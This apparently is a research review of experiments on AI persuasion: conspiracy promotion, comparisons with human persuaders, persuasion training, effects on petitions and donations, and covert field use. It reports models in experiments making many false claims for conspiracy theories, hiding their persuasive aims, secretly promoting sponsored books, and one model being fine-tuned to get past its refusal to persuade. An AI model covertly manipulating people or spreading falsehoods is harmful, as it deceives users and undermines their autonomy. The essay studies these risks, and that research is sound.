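Differences in the models' willingness to promote the theory explain some of this. Claude tried to promote it in 97 percent of the conversations where its instructions said to, and Gemini in 88 percent. GPT-5.2, the fourth model, tried in only 21 percent and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14.0 points among people it was supposed to convince. Willingness to lie explains less, since Claude was more persuasive than Gemini even though 41 percent of Claude's supporting claims were false, compared with 89 percent of Gemini's.

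A model's willingness to persuade also varies with the topic. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics, although older GPT and Claude models had attempted it almost every time on topics that were only controversial or conspiratorial. A ranking by persuasive effect can therefore change between topics because a model declines to argue, even if its ability stays the same.

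Persuasive power also varied by theory. For each of 18 kinds of theory, Costello and colleagues estimated the gap in belief that opened between people who heard the case for it and people who heard the case against it. The gap was 38.7 points for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51, the secret US air base. The method, scale and country were the same for both. But participants chose their own theories, so those who discussed September 11 may have been easier to persuade in general.

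The gap varied about as much across people as across theories. It was an estimated 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable quarter. Participants who already trusted AI changed their views more, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. Political identity made no reliable difference.

The two sides were no longer similarly persuasive when the outcome was what people would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the chat. After hearing the case against a theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that share rose by less than 9 points with either Claude or Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant.

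### Seven studies of AI against human persuaders

There have been too few comparable experiments to tell, by pooling their results, which features make a model more persuasive. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found seven studies that directly compared AI with human persuaders, with a total of 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons.

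On average, AI and humans were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI (95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.09). But the 12 results varied far more than chance would explain. I², the estimated share of variation between results that reflects real differences instead of sampling error, was 76 percent. AI is evidently more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others.

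Hölbling and colleagues then tested whether the model, the format (a single message or a conversation) and the topic explain why results differ between studies. None of the three made a significant difference on its own, but each did when all three were in one equation. They estimate that AI does 0.49 standard deviations worse with a single message than in a conversation and 0.22 worse on politics than on health, and that Claude does 0.24 worse than GPT-4. Together, the three factors account for 82 percent of the variation between studies.

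The equation has six adjustable numbers and only 12 results to fit, and the paper warns that it may be fitting noise. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The three factors overlap so much that the data can barely separate their effects. For example, all four comparisons on health used single messages written by GPT-3 or GPT-4, and all three with Claude used conversations about politics or a quiz.

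The equation predicts that AI is more persuasive about health than about politics, while DeepMind found the opposite. The results don't strictly conflict, because the equation compares AI with human persuaders and DeepMind compared it with cards. AI will look better in the first comparison on topics where human writers are weak, and in the second where the cards are weak. The equation also predicts that a GPT-4 model in conversation about health would beat human persuaders by 0.44 standard deviations, though none of the seven studies tested that combination. DeepMind tested conversations about health with a newer model, Gemini, and found that its advantage was smallest there.

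## Does persuasion training carry over to new issues?

Training can make a language model more persuasive, but few experiments have tested trained models on issues that weren't in the training data. The largest experiment used the same issues for training and testing. Most of the others measured how well the models persuaded other language models rather than people.

### Training on 56,000 conversations with people

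*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. Effects are percentage-point differences from a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

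The first experiment supplied data for two kinds of persuasion training. One was SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The other left the persuader unchanged and used a reward model to choose its replies. The reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations, predicts how much a reply will change the person's opinion. At each turn the persuader drafts at least 12 replies and sends the one with the highest predicted effect.

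Hackenburg and colleagues tried both methods on two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. The reward model added 2.32 points on average. SFT added 0.26, which could be chance. With the reward model, the 8B model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Commercial models gained much less. The reward model made no difference to three OpenAI models in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points across four models in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a commercial model's drafts may be too similar to give the reward model much to choose between.

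This table compares these gains with the effects of other changes:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of the older one (August 2024) | 3.50 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times the computing power in the model's original training | 1.59 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
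| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| SFT, open models | 0.26 |

Among open models with identical chat training, a tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points, so the reward model helped about as much as an 18-fold increase. A simple instruction to use facts and evidence helped nearly as much. The reward model only chose between replies to the same instruction, so its gain is in addition to any gain from better instructions.

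Hackenburg and colleagues argue that information is the common factor in most of the successful changes. When they compared different instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation went with another 0.30 points of persuasion. If the reward model mainly favoured replies with more facts, its benefit should carry over to new issues, because a model can cite facts about almost anything. But the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation with the open models. At 0.30 points each, that predicts a gain of about 0.35 points, far less than the actual 2.32. The rest must come from something else, which could include knowing which arguments work on a particular issue. The reward model also lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

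### Were the issues new?

The trained models were tested on issues already covered in the reward model's training. The training conversations covered all 707 issues, with an average of about 80 conversations per issue, and the tests used 697 of those issues. When the reward model scored a reply about a tax proposal, its score could therefore reflect how dozens of earlier participants had reacted to arguments about the same proposal.

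The gain carried over to new participants from the same population. It also carried over to another model, since the reward model was trained on conversations with GPT-4o but helped Llama more than it helped GPT-4o. But we can't tell from this experiment whether the reward model learned what persuades people in general or what works on each issue. Training it on half the issues and testing it on the other half would distinguish the two.

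A smaller study, published in October 2026, comes closer to testing new issues on people. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political and social questions, such as whether to expand the Supreme Court. One group read neutral texts, and another read texts by GPT-4. The other three read texts from successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

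- The first version had SFT on web pages about conspiracy theories. The researchers included this stage because the model otherwise refused to follow instructions to be more persuasive.
- The second also had SFT on persuasive arguments.
- The third added preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. Here the better argument was the one that had changed people's minds more.

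The persuasive arguments came from a collection published by Anthropic, and the ten questions came from a separate study of debates with GPT-4. So most of the questions were probably new to the model, although some may overlap with Anthropic's claims.

Supervised fine-tuning on arguments increased the average opinion change from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization raised it only to 0.185, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than the neutral texts did (0.055 and 0.056).

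This is the best evidence from human participants that persuasion training carries over to new issues, but it is weak. The comparison model had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so training on arguments may only have restored an ability to argue that the original Llama already had. That would also explain why SFT helped here but not in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where the models could already converse well before training.

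GPT-4's failure is also suspicious, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points. A follow-up analysis by Dalmiere and colleagues predicts that, for someone with a typical starting opinion, preference optimization lowers the opinion change by 0.121. This prediction is hard to reconcile with averages of 0.178 and 0.185.

The effects also depended on the question. Across all five groups, opinions moved by 0.225 on statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico, but by only 0.017 on whether social networks make people stupid. The differences between the groups also varied by question, so the average gain over ten questions poorly predicts the gain on a new question.

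### Training a small model to persuade other models

Experiments with people are expensive, so many researchers train persuaders against other language models instead. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its training on Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how a sender can influence a rational receiver by choosing what to reveal.

Suppose 30 percent of a dealer's cars are sound, and a customer will buy a car only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be sound. She never buys if the dealer reveals nothing, and she buys 30 percent of the time if he reveals everything. He can do better by committing to an inspection that passes every sound car and three in seven of the faulty ones. Out of 100 cars, 30 sound ones and 30 faulty ones then pass. A car that passes is 50 percent likely to be sound, so she buys 60 percent of the time, even though she knows how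 the inspection works. The theory's main constraint is that her beliefs after the inspection must average to the belief she started with: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30 percent.

Cheng and You's implementation is simpler than the theory. A sender model argues for a claim, and a receiver model rates its support for the claim from 1 to 7. The sender's reward is the rise in that rating.

They used RL to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one receiver, Llama 3.1 8B, then tested it on two other receivers. They tried two RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table gives the average rise in the rating after three rounds of argument. DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger model without this training.

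| Receiver | Untrained 3B | After PPO | After GRPO | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

The gain carried over to the new receivers, but unevenly. PPO added 0.17 points with the familiar Llama, 0.33 with Mistral and only 0.06 with Qwen. The trained model had 92 percent of DeepSeek-R1's effect on Mistral, but only 30 percent of its effect on Llama.

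Cheng and You drew their claims from four collections of human arguments and used all four for both training and testing, so they did not test whether the gains hold on an unfamiliar dataset. With the familiar receiver, PPO's gain over three rounds ranged from 0.09 to 0.32 points across the four, so the gain on a fifth collection would be hard to predict.

In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three models try to convince a listener model of false claims, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris instead of Munich. They used preference optimization on 3,000 facts to teach the models to choose effective tactics, then tested them on 1,919 facts not used in training.

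When the models chose their own tactics, training raised the success rate on new facts from 29.0 to 30.2 percent for Llama and from 68.1 to 69.6 percent for Falcon, but lowered it from 44.4 to 40.8 percent for Qwen. The two gains are small enough to be chance. Ju and colleagues report better results when they told the models which of 11 tactics to use. Llama improved with all 11 and Falcon with 10, but Qwen got worse with seven. Overall, the training clearly helped Llama, helped Falcon a little, and probably harmed Qwen.

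### One set of tactics in 35 subject areas

A model might not need training if the same tactics work on most subjects. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a list of 31 tactics, such as starting with a small request or setting a deadline. GPT-4o wrote one message for each of 1,000 scenarios from 35 subject areas, and another model, o3, compared each message with one written without the list.

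GPT-4o with the list won 54 percent of these comparisons and lost 15 percent. Against a version with only ten tactics, it won 35 percent and lost 26 percent. It won more often than it lost in most areas, but many areas had too few scenarios to draw firm conclusions. Education had 157, while 13 of the 35 areas had fewer than 20, including negotiation with five and law with four. The longer list won none of the four law comparisons, but this would happen about 18 percent of the time even if its true win rate in law were the overall 35 percent.

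The results also depend on the preferences of o3, the judge. GPT-4o with the longer list of tactics nearly always opened a conversation with a question, and its opening messages lost to those of the ten-tactic version twice as often as they won. The judge often preferred a direct pitch, but people might prefer an opening question.

### Simulated audiences and real ones

A persuader trained by RL can learn tricks that work only on its training audience, just as some of the bargaining models learned habits that worked on only one opponent. In tests by Ju and colleagues, repeating the false claim raised the success rate from 44 to 55 percent when Qwen played both persuader and listener, but lowered it from 29 to 26 percent when Llama played both. A model rewarded for convincing Qwen would probably learn to repeat itself, and might then do worse at convincing Llama.

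*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (October 2026) describes a reward based on the change in a listener model's belief after each turn, measured from the model's internal probabilities instead of its reply. The trained persuader also worked on listener models that were not used in training. This doesn't show that it would work on people, because testing on several listener models catches reliance on the quirks of a single model, but not on quirks that language models share.

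Model audiences can also differ greatly from human ones. In one of Cheng and You's examples, the receiver begins neutral on whether ice melts when heated, and the untrained sender leaves it neutral. The trained sender writes a longer answer, which wrongly states that the melting point rises as the ice warms, and the receiver moves towards agreement.

Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 conversations. In 77 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the round, the reviewers thought the receiver had reacted in a reasonable direction. However, nobody tried to persuade the reviewers, and a reaction can look reasonable in a transcript even if the same message would not persuade most people.

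Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model is a kind of simulated audience, although it learned from real people's reactions. Choosing the highest-scoring of 12 replies always raises the predicted effect or leaves it unchanged. But in the second experiment, choosing replies this way didn't make the three commercial models any more persuasive to people, which could only be discovered by testing on people.

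*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes the most direct comparison of simulated and human audiences, though it involves no training. In its experiments, o3 and human persuaders tried to influence either people or a bot programmed to decide rationally. With human targets who acted on their own preferences, o3 succeeded 66 percent of the time and human persuaders 45 percent. The same information would have persuaded the bot far less often. Human persuaders could persuade the bot when they had to, but o3 could not, so testing only on the bot would have underestimated o3's ability to persuade people.

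An easily persuaded audience could cause the opposite error. One message from Cheng and You's untrained 3B model raised Mistral's rating by 1.21 points on the seven-point scale, but the same model had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B's rating (−0.01).

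## Does skill at changing opinions extend to changing behaviour?

Language models can change people's behaviour as well as their opinions. But the approach that changes opinions most doesn't necessarily produce the most action, so a model's effect on opinions is an unreliable guide to its effect on behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from one group of researchers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June, found that AI beat expert human persuaders both at changing opinions and at raising money for charity. Two months earlier, five of the same researchers had published two experiments with real petitions, in which effects on opinions and effects on actions seemed unrelated.

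### Signing real petitions

The petition experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the UK, 8,000 in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. Each participant was assigned one of eight issues that had a live petition, such as the campaign group Liberty's petition against facial recognition or the Woodland Trust's petition to protect trees. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation running it on seven-point scales, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and gave the ratings again. A pop-up then let them sign by entering a name and email address, which went to the petition's own website.

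The model was told to get the participant to sign without revealing this aim. About a fifth of participants formed a control group, who chatted about a neutral topic such as fluoride or recycling and could also sign.

Persuasion raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. In the first experiment, participants could also donate part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 and earn the organisation 3p a click.

Some of the rise in signing may come simply from spending several minutes on the cause before being asked to sign, since the control group talked about something else. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, where the control group read arguments on cards, petition signing was only about 7 points higher with the chatbot.

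The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people each:

- stirring empathy or outrage with vivid descriptions
- making an if-then plan for when, where and how to act
- telling participants that they are the kind of person who acts on their values
- asking for a series of small commitments, each firmer than the last
- getting participants to imagine regretting that they did nothing
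- giving facts about the issue
- giving facts about how much difference one person's action makes
- letting the model choose freely among all of these

All eight strategies produced more action than supplying as much information as possible, the strategy that had worked best on opinions in earlier research. The eight differed little from one another. The second experiment had no group with the older strategy, so the comparison with it seems to rest on the first experiment, which used older Claude and Gemini models and two different petitions. Better models could account for part of the improvement.

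### How firm is the missing correlation?

The researchers found no evidence that conversations with larger effects on opinions also had larger effects on actions. They had planned this test in advance only for the second experiment.

The correlation is between treatment effects, so each data point compares the control group with a group of people who had the same kind of conversation. It doesn't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

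With few groups, such a correlation is very imprecise. A correlation of zero across eight strategies would have a 95 percent interval from about −0.7 to 0.7. Dividing each strategy's participants among the second experiment's four models would give 32 groups and narrow the interval to about ±0.35, but each group would contain only about 250 people. The signing rate in a group that size has a standard error of about 3 points, which is large compared with the small differences between strategies.

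This kind of noise also pulls a correlation towards zero. If half the variation in each set of estimated effects were noise, a true correlation of 0.8 would show up as about 0.4. A moderate link between the two effects could therefore have gone unnoticed.

The result about information is firmer. For the second experiment, the researchers planned to compare the two fact-based strategies with the other six, once for opinions and once for actions. Supplying information did more to change opinions, as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, but gave no clear advantage over strategies such as plans or emotion in getting people to act. With about 2,000 people in one group and 6,000 in the other, this comparison should usually detect a 4-point difference in signing. Both fact-based strategies still beat the older one, as did the other six.

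### Why people can agree and do nothing

Persuasion's effects on opinions and actions can easily differ when they occur in different people. For example, half of a group might oppose a petition, rating it 2 out of 7, while the other half support it, rating it 6. If a conversation moved every opponent up to 4, the average rating would rise by one point, but nobody at 4 would want to sign. A different conversation could persuade 40 percent of the supporters to sign now instead of putting it off, which would raise signing by 20 percentage points without changing any ratings.

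Research on behaviour change gives some reason to expect that facts in particular do little to change what people do. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviewed meta-analyses from many fields and ranked interventions by their effect on behaviour. Among interventions aimed at individuals, programmes that teach knowledge ranked last. Education changed climate-related behaviour by only 0.09 standard deviations, and giving people information about vaccines barely changed uptake (an odds ratio of 1.04). Interventions aimed at general attitudes did slightly better, and those aimed at practical skills, attitudes towards the specific act, or habits did better still. Making the behaviour easier to carry out was the most effective of all.

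Albarracín and colleagues distinguish an attitude towards a thing, such as cars, from an attitude towards an act, such as driving to work. By that distinction, supporting a petition's cause is different from wanting to sign it. Still, the ranking compares different programmes tested on different behaviours, and few of them resemble a ten-minute argument with a chatbot followed by the option to press a button.

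By contrast, Daniel O'Keefe found in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) that the version of a message that did better on attitudes generally did better on intentions and behaviour too, by a similar margin. He compared 22 variations in how messages are written, using 317 studies. If that held for chatbots, a developer could learn which prompt would move people to act by measuring only opinions.

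Both findings could be right. Rewriting a message changes how someone argues, and a better argument may influence both opinions and actions. An if-then plan can produce action without changing an opinion, because it doesn't argue for anything. O'Keefe's comparison also draws on far more studies than the two petition experiments, so it is less vulnerable to noise.

Changing people's minds can also change their behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing what people intended to do. An average shift of 0.66 standard deviations in intention led to a shift of 0.36 in behaviour, a little over half as much. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, another meta-analysis, found that interventions which change attitudes promote healthier behaviour. But an intention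 to do something is much closer to doing it than an opinion about an issue such as facial recognition is, so a smaller share of a change in opinion probably carries over to behaviour.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues first compared language models with human experts at changing opinions. Across four experiments, they recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, the conversations covered ten UK policies, such as raising the state pension age, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

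AI was more persuasive than all four groups of human persuaders: ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and professional canvassers. The experts had time to research the issues and could win cash bonuses, in some cases £1,000. The 19 canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved opinions 6.9 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved opinions 5.9 points further than the canvassers did (95 percent interval 4.3 to 7.5), or about 12.8 points more than the neutral chat.

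After coaching, the debaters still lost to the AI that had beaten them. They had practised against it, reviewed their past results and seen what it would have written at key moments.

They could draw level only with a slower, terser version. For this test, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' own averages of 51 words a message and 92 seconds a reply. Models follow length instructions loosely, so the researchers reset the instruction every day. If a share *p* of the planned data was in and messages so far averaged *M* words, the next day's target was

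(51 − *pM*)/(1 − *p*).

For example, if the first 40 percent of conversations had averaged 60 words, the target for the rest would be (51 − 24)/0.6 = 45 words.

The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, each fell by nearly 12 points, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was small and not statistically significant.

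AI seems to win arguments largely by conveying more information in the time available. The test can't prove that the facts themselves matter, because the limits also made the AI slower and briefer, and a persuader who writes more usually makes more claims. But it suggests that much of the AI's advantage comes from typing speed, which would matter less in a spoken conversation.

Asking a model to give more information doesn't always make it more persuasive, even when the aim is only to change opinions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the information prompt from *The Levers of Political Persuasion* on two American issues, immigration and the minimum wage. The prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 very slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

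### Raising money

AI kept its lead over human experts when the goal was action, which might not have happened if information were better at changing opinions than at prompting action. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

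In the June version of the results, AI raised giving by 17.2p per person compared with a neutral chat, nearly three times the canvassers' 6.4p. In the November revision, the figures are 21.3p and 6.6p, a ratio of more than three. The ratio is very uncertain because the June interval for the canvassers ran from 0 to 12.8p. The difference between AI and the canvassers is better established, at 10.8p in June with an interval of 6.4p to 15.1p. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

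The researchers could no longer detect the effect when they offered the same people another £1, typically four and a half months later.

The AI had different instructions from those in the opinion experiments and was told to explain what a donation achieves in practice, one of the strategies that had worked for petitions. The canvassers used their own methods, which they had developed over years, though perhaps not for typed conversations. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, including six it had not been told to use. But people who enjoy a conversation may rate everything about it highly, so these ratings don't show which technique raised the money.

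This result is compatible with the petition experiments because it compares AI with people, while they compare AI conversations with one another. Suppose that a fact-heavy AI moves opinions by 12 points and raises 10p, an AI that concentrates on planning moves opinions by 9 points and raises 15p, and a human moves opinions by 7 points and raises 6p. Both AIs beat the human at both tasks, but the AI that changes opinions more raises less money than the other AI. The fourth experiment tested only one set of instructions, so it can't show whether real tactics follow this pattern.

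AI can have an advantage in fundraising even when it can't write longer appeals than people. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, limited both GPT-4.5 and human writers to 280 characters in appeals for cancer charities. In two experiments with about 650 Americans each, the AI's appeals still attracted slightly more money. The human writers were behavioural science students in one experiment and paid members of the public in the other, not professional fundraisers. Each participant divided just 10 cents between six charities and themselves. Money given to one charity could come at the expense of another, so the result doesn't show that AI increased giving overall.

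### Convincing advice that changed nothing

People can also find a model's advice very convincing without measurably changing their behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the AI's advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing than the human advice. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and the differences were not statistically significant. The plausible effect of AI advice, compared with no advice, ranges from donating about £10 less to £1 more.

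The model had instructions to advise, not to persuade. In 87 percent of conversations, it endorsed what the person was already inclined to do, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The result is therefore little evidence of how much the model could have raised had it tried. It does show that people's ratings of how convincing a model is can't substitute for a record of what those people did.

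### Do the same models lead on both?

It is still unclear whether the models that change opinions most also change behaviour most, because most studies that compare models measure only one of the two. Chen and colleagues ranked models by how much they changed people's opinions, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both issues. It raised the share of people who agreed with the side it argued for by 22.4 percentage points on immigration and 15.9 on the minimum wage. Grok 4, the weakest model overall, raised it by 18.8 and 12.7 points. A campaign video on immigration raised it by 13.5 points.

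*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared models by their effect on behaviour. In the experiment, 2,012 regular ebook readers chose a book to keep from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. Of those who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent of those who used a chatbot told to promote them. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8 percent chose one, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote.

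The effect is much larger than in the petition experiments, but a reader gives up almost nothing by switching from one unread book to another. People who had talked to the promoting chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered $1 instead, so they didn't seem to value it less.

The five models in this experiment, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not differ significantly, but the experiment was too small to show that they were equally good. Each model promoted books to only about 80 people under each set of instructions, so a difference between two models would have had to be roughly 15 points to be significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Chen and colleagues found gaps of around 4 points on opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent performer in Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion experiments and then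 raised a lot of money, but no other model took part in the fundraising, so its result can't be compared with theirs.

The petition experiments come closest to answering the question. They measured opinions and signatures in the same people, and the second experiment assigned about 2,000 persuasive conversations to each of four models. Separate effects for each model on each outcome would show whether the model that changed opinions most also increased signatures most, though four models are too few to settle the question.

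A proper test would need to measure both opinion change and behaviour for perhaps a dozen models, all working on the same issues. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference in petition signing between two models takes about 1,500 conversations with each. Twelve models would need 18,000, about as many as the two petition experiments collected in total. Each model would also need to try several strategies for each outcome, because a single prompt can favour one model over another.

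## Do results from experiments hold in ordinary use?

Language models seem to change opinions much less in ordinary use than in experiments. This could be because they are less persuasive outside experiments, or because few people have persuasive conversations with them. The average effect across a population is roughly the share of people who have such a conversation times the average effect on those people. A chatbot that moves opinions by 20 points but reaches one person in 100 has an average effect of 0.2 points, the same as a chatbot that reaches everyone and moves each person by 0.2 points. But only the first chatbot's average effect could grow by reaching more people.

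### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that compared persuasion during everyday chatbot use with persuasion in an arranged conversation. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that argued against the user's earlier view of a certain economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

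Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The covert effect could easily be zero. If the three groups were about the same size, its standard error is roughly 0.02 to 0.04, depending on how well people's earlier answers predict their later ones. Even the top of the widest plausible interval, about 0.12, is a third of the effect of the open conversation.

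The participants were evidently persuadable, since the 21-point effect is in the range that Chen and colleagues found in their survey experiments. So people who had been using a chatbot for weeks still showed the usual experimental effect, as long as the researchers arranged the conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

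### Rare exposure or weak arguments?

The two averages can't show whether the covert arguments were weak or the policy simply seldom came up. If the covert chatbot had no effect on people who never touched on the policy, its effect on the others is the average effect divided by their share of the group. This table gives that effect for four possible shares:

| Share of users with whom the policy came up | Effect on those users (standard deviations) |
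|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.03 |

If the policy came up in conversations with about one in ten users, the covert arguments worked about as well on those users as an open conversation did. If it came up with every user, the covert arguments were less than a tenth as effective as an open conversation.

Counting the relevant conversations would be of limited help, because dividing the estimated effect by the small share of users exposed also magnifies its uncertainty. If one user in ten was exposed, a standard error of 0.03 becomes 0.3, and an estimate of 0.34 is then compatible with no effect. Users who raised the policy should be compared with users in the unmodified group who also raised it, rather than with users who didn't, since people who bring up a policy probably care more about it. Adding a group whose chatbot brought up the policy itself, say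 once a week, would separate the two explanations better.

Secrecy is unlikely to have weakened the covert chatbot's arguments. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them makes it less persuasive, at least on policy issues chosen because AI had been especially persuasive about them. But someone who mentions a policy while asking for help with something else may read only a sentence or two about it. In the policy experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes and stayed on the issue, which gave the AI time to supply many facts. A passing remark may therefore have little effect, even from a very persuasive model.

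There is some evidence that people seldom choose to discuss politics with a chatbot. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on a news feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people (under 1 percent) were willing to talk about politics with an AI. This figure is second-hand, and it doesn't show how often the subject came up in Kalla's experiment, because someone who turns down a political conversation could still mention an economic policy at some point in two months.

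### The missing influence

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI can persuade people better than professionals can, its influence should be visible in elections and on social media, but it isn't. His example is the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90 percent of this spending and lost heavily. Effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing towards Republicans, but polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

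This is weak evidence about persuasive skill. Like any other advertisement, one made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and any effect that came before the last polls would already have shown up in those polls.

Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more useful because they concern chatbots that could hold a conversation. In one campaign, only 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied to the chatbot. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is far longer than most experiments last. But they were only about 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters the chatbot contacted.

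Even a chatbot that lost no skill outside the laboratory would have had little effect on such an election. If the 1.7% of targeted voters who replied had changed their views as much as people did in Kalla's open conversation, by 21 percentage points, the average effect on all targeted voters would have been about 0.36 points (0.017 × 21). That is too small to detect in an election where the polls were wrong by four points. The lack of a visible swing is good evidence against a large effect on the whole electorate, but weak evidence about how persuasive the chatbot was to the people who answered.

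Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's reports on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. The first report, from 2024, covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Again, these operations reached few people, so their arguments had little chance to persuade anyone.

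His explanation is that experiments are "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, they may not hold their views strongly, and the AI can write long messages that they trust by default. Some of these conditions give the AI an opportunity to persuade, while others make persuasion easier once a conversation has begun. A model that could persuade people with weak opinions but not those with strong ones would have limited skill, even if it had everyone's attention.

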